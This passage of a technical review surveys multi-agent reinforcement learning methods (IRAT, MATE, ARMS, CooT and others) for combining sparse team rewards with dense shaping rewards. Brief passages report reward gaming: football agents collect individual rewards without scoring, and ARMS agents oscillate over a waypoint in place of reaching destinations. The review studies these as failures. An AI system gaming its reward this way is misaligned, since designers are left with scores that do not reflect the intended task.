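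Wang and colleagues object that evolving whole teams takes too much computing and memory for practical use, and that the team's results never guide the individual learners in return. They did not test MERL, however. Their own method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the agent's dense reward and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the same experience but with the sparse team reward, and it is the one the agent uses afterwards. Two penalties keep the policies close together:

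$$\text{individual policy: } J_{\text{ind}} - \alpha D, \qquad \text{team policy: } J_{\text{team}} - \beta D.$$

Each J is the policy's own learning objective, and D measures how differently the two policies choose actions. Early in training β is large, so the team policy imitates the individual one and learns basic skills. Later β shrinks and α grows, which pulls the individual policy toward behaviour that helps the team.

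Wang and colleagues tested IRAT on three small tasks in which the individual reward was helpful, misleading or in conflict with the goal.

| Task | What earns the team reward | Individual reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five predators chase two prey | At least two predators hit the same prey | Being close to prey and hitting any of them | IRAT did best; simply adding the rewards did worse than the individual reward alone |
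| Four agents look for two landmarks | At least two agents reach a landmark together | Being close to the nearest undiscovered landmark, so it drops after each discovery | The other methods found one landmark at most; IRAT earned more |
| Three agents attack a tiny landmark | All three reach it together | Being close to the landmark and avoiding collisions, which are inevitable there | IRAT earned far more than the others |

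Simply adding the individual and team rewards together can be fragile, as another test shows. The original hunting game penalised predators for their distance from the prey. Wang and colleagues replaced this individual penalty with a positive reward for closeness, which gives the predators the same guidance. Every other method that used the individual reward then earned a higher team reward, apparently because the penalties had been cancelling out the team's points. IRAT did equally well with both versions.

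In simulated football, IRAT averaged six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents that learned only from the sparse reward for scoring goals eventually scored as many as IRAT, but only near the end of the 50 million steps. Agents trained only on individual rewards began to score less after about 15 million steps, as they found ways to collect those rewards without scoring.

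IRAT removes the weight between the two rewards but still needs hand-written rewards. The football players' individual rewards contain 11 amounts, such as 0.4 for a successful pass and 0.16 for a shot from a promising position. The schedules for α and β also depend on the task. In the hunting game, α grew from 0 to 1 over 2 million steps, while in football it grew from 0 to 0.005 over 10 million. A designer with a new task would not know which of these to start from, so they would still have some tuning to do, on the schedules instead of the weight.

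*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) takes the separation further with a method called MATE. Each agent has one policy for each extra reward, called an assistance reward, and one for the true reward. A controller trained only on the true reward chooses which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the experience any of them collects. If an assistance reward turns out to be harmful, the controller can stop using that reward's policy, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much the reward should count.

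The test was a StarCraft battle in which the true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward counted only the damage the agents inflicted, so they gained nothing from it by protecting themselves. Agents trained on the assistance reward alone, on the sum of the two rewards, or on a weighted sum won about half their battles. Agents trained on the true reward alone did not learn a good policy because that reward was too sparse. Only MATE and IRAT consistently won close to 100 percent of battles.

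This is strong evidence against simply adding rewards, but the task also suited the method. Agents that sought only damage won half their battles, so p for the true reward rose to about one half, and the controller had plenty of wins and losses to learn from. If a rescue team's assistance rewards almost never led to a treated victim, its controller would still rarely receive the true reward. With MATE, the designer still has to choose the assistance rewards, and at least one of them has to lead to success reasonably often. MATE also has to train an additional policy for each one.

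### Learning a dense reward from the sparse one

A program can also learn the dense reward itself. ARMS (Abboud and Gal, 2026) repeatedly compares two short stretches of an agent's experience and checks which one earned more of the original reward. It trains a network to assign a reward to every step so that the better stretch also has the higher total. Like LCA, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, but its rankings come from the original reward instead of a language model.

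Abboud and Gal prove that, in a world without randomness, the Nash equilibria stay the same if the new reward ranks every possible course of events exactly as the original does. The network learns only an approximate ranking from stretches of 16 steps, so the guarantee motivates the method but doesn't necessarily hold for the trained agents.

ARMS was tested on path-finding, where agents on a grid with obstacles must reach one destination after another without blocking each other. The original reward was a small amount for every waypoint on a planned route. To make it sparser, the program added up this reward and gave agents the total only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. The table shows how much of the original reward 16 agents were collecting by the end of training with IPPO. The middle column shows the results with a hand-written potential-based reward that uses the distance to the destination.

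| Payment every | No shaping | Hand-written distance reward | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 steps | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 steps | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

ARMS gained most when the agents received the reward least often, and had no advantage when they received it at every step. The hand-written reward helped little, probably in part because it measured distance as if there were no obstacles, although obstacles covered 30 percent of the map.

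However, as in Alqithami's warehouse, the agents behind these figures earned a high reward while hardly reaching any destinations. With the same settings, 16 agents trained with ARMS made 0.002 arrivals per step, or about one arrival every two episodes for the whole team. They had learned to move back and forth over a waypoint and collect its reward every other step.

Abboud and Gal fixed much of this by raising PPO's exploration coefficient, a weight that encourages agents to keep trying different actions, from 0.023 to 0.35. The 16 agents then made about eight arrivals per episode. Arrivals in teams of 32 rose from fewer than three to about 30. A team of eight trained with MAPPO barely improved, from 0.8 to 1.3, so the best value probably depends on the algorithm and the team size. On 50 new maps, agents trained with ARMS and the higher coefficient also collided less. Teams of 32 had 4.3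 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the hand-written reward and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal reported arrivals only for ARMS, so it is unclear how many more destinations its agents reached than the others.

ARMS replaces the hand-written shaping terms, but its success came to depend on a different weight. Shrinking the learned reward to a tenth of its size also greatly improved the results, even though scale alone should not change which policy is best. Like the tests of TAR², these experiments delayed a frequent reward. ARMS cannot rank stretches of experience that have all earned zero.

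### Partners trained on different rewards

Tuning can cause trouble even when it succeeds. Two companies might build rescue robots with the same goal but different shaping weights, and each robot would act as if its partner had habits like its own. Powell and colleagues studied this problem in Overcooked, where their agents had to work with partners that shared the soup reward but had learned under unknown, randomly chosen shaping weights.

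Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights instead of looking for a single best one. They trained a separate population of agents on each set for 100 million steps and took one agent from each population. In play, the ten agents vote on every action. The table shows the average soup reward for four ways of choosing the weights and, for comparison, for a vote among ten agents that all learned from the same standard weights.

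| How the ten sets were chosen | Random3 kitchen | Random0 Medium kitchen | Unident S kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard weights every time | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| At random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| By a language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| By a network that predicts performance | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Spread evenly over the range of each weight | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

Varied weights helped in every kitchen. Voting also helped on its own, since a single agent trained on the standard weights scored only 20.6, 15.0 and 22.5. Powell and colleagues did not repeat the test with partners trained on matching weights, so the results show how to cope with different partners but not how much the difference lowers the score.

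The language model and the prediction network both chose weights using the results of 41 earlier training experiments. Spreading the weights evenly required no earlier results and did about as well as the prediction network, so for this purpose, covering the range mattered at least as much as finding the best point in it. A designer no longer has to pick one best set of weights, but has to train ten populations and still choose the six terms and their ranges.

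Agents can also adapt to a partner while they work together. Wang and colleagues designed CooT to do this by giving a network a record of the last five episodes with the same partner. In Bothway Coordination, CooT averaged 101.9 without any dense reward of its own, compared with 55.0 for HSP. In Coordination Ring, it scored 38.3, slightly below HSP's 41.1. But CooT learned to make soup by imitating 36 agents rather than discovering how to do it itself. Each of those agents had trained alongside a partner with its own weighted reward for events in the kitchen, so producing the examples had already required a designer to work on rewards.

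In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train an agent to predict where its partner is and what it will do next, since the partner is often out of sight. With 12 unfamiliar partners, the agent scored 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, and the next best method scored 77.3. In another kitchen, the two best methods were nearly equal, at 25.4 and 24.0. The agent can make its predictions without knowing the partner's reward, but the designer has to choose how much each kind of prediction counts during training.
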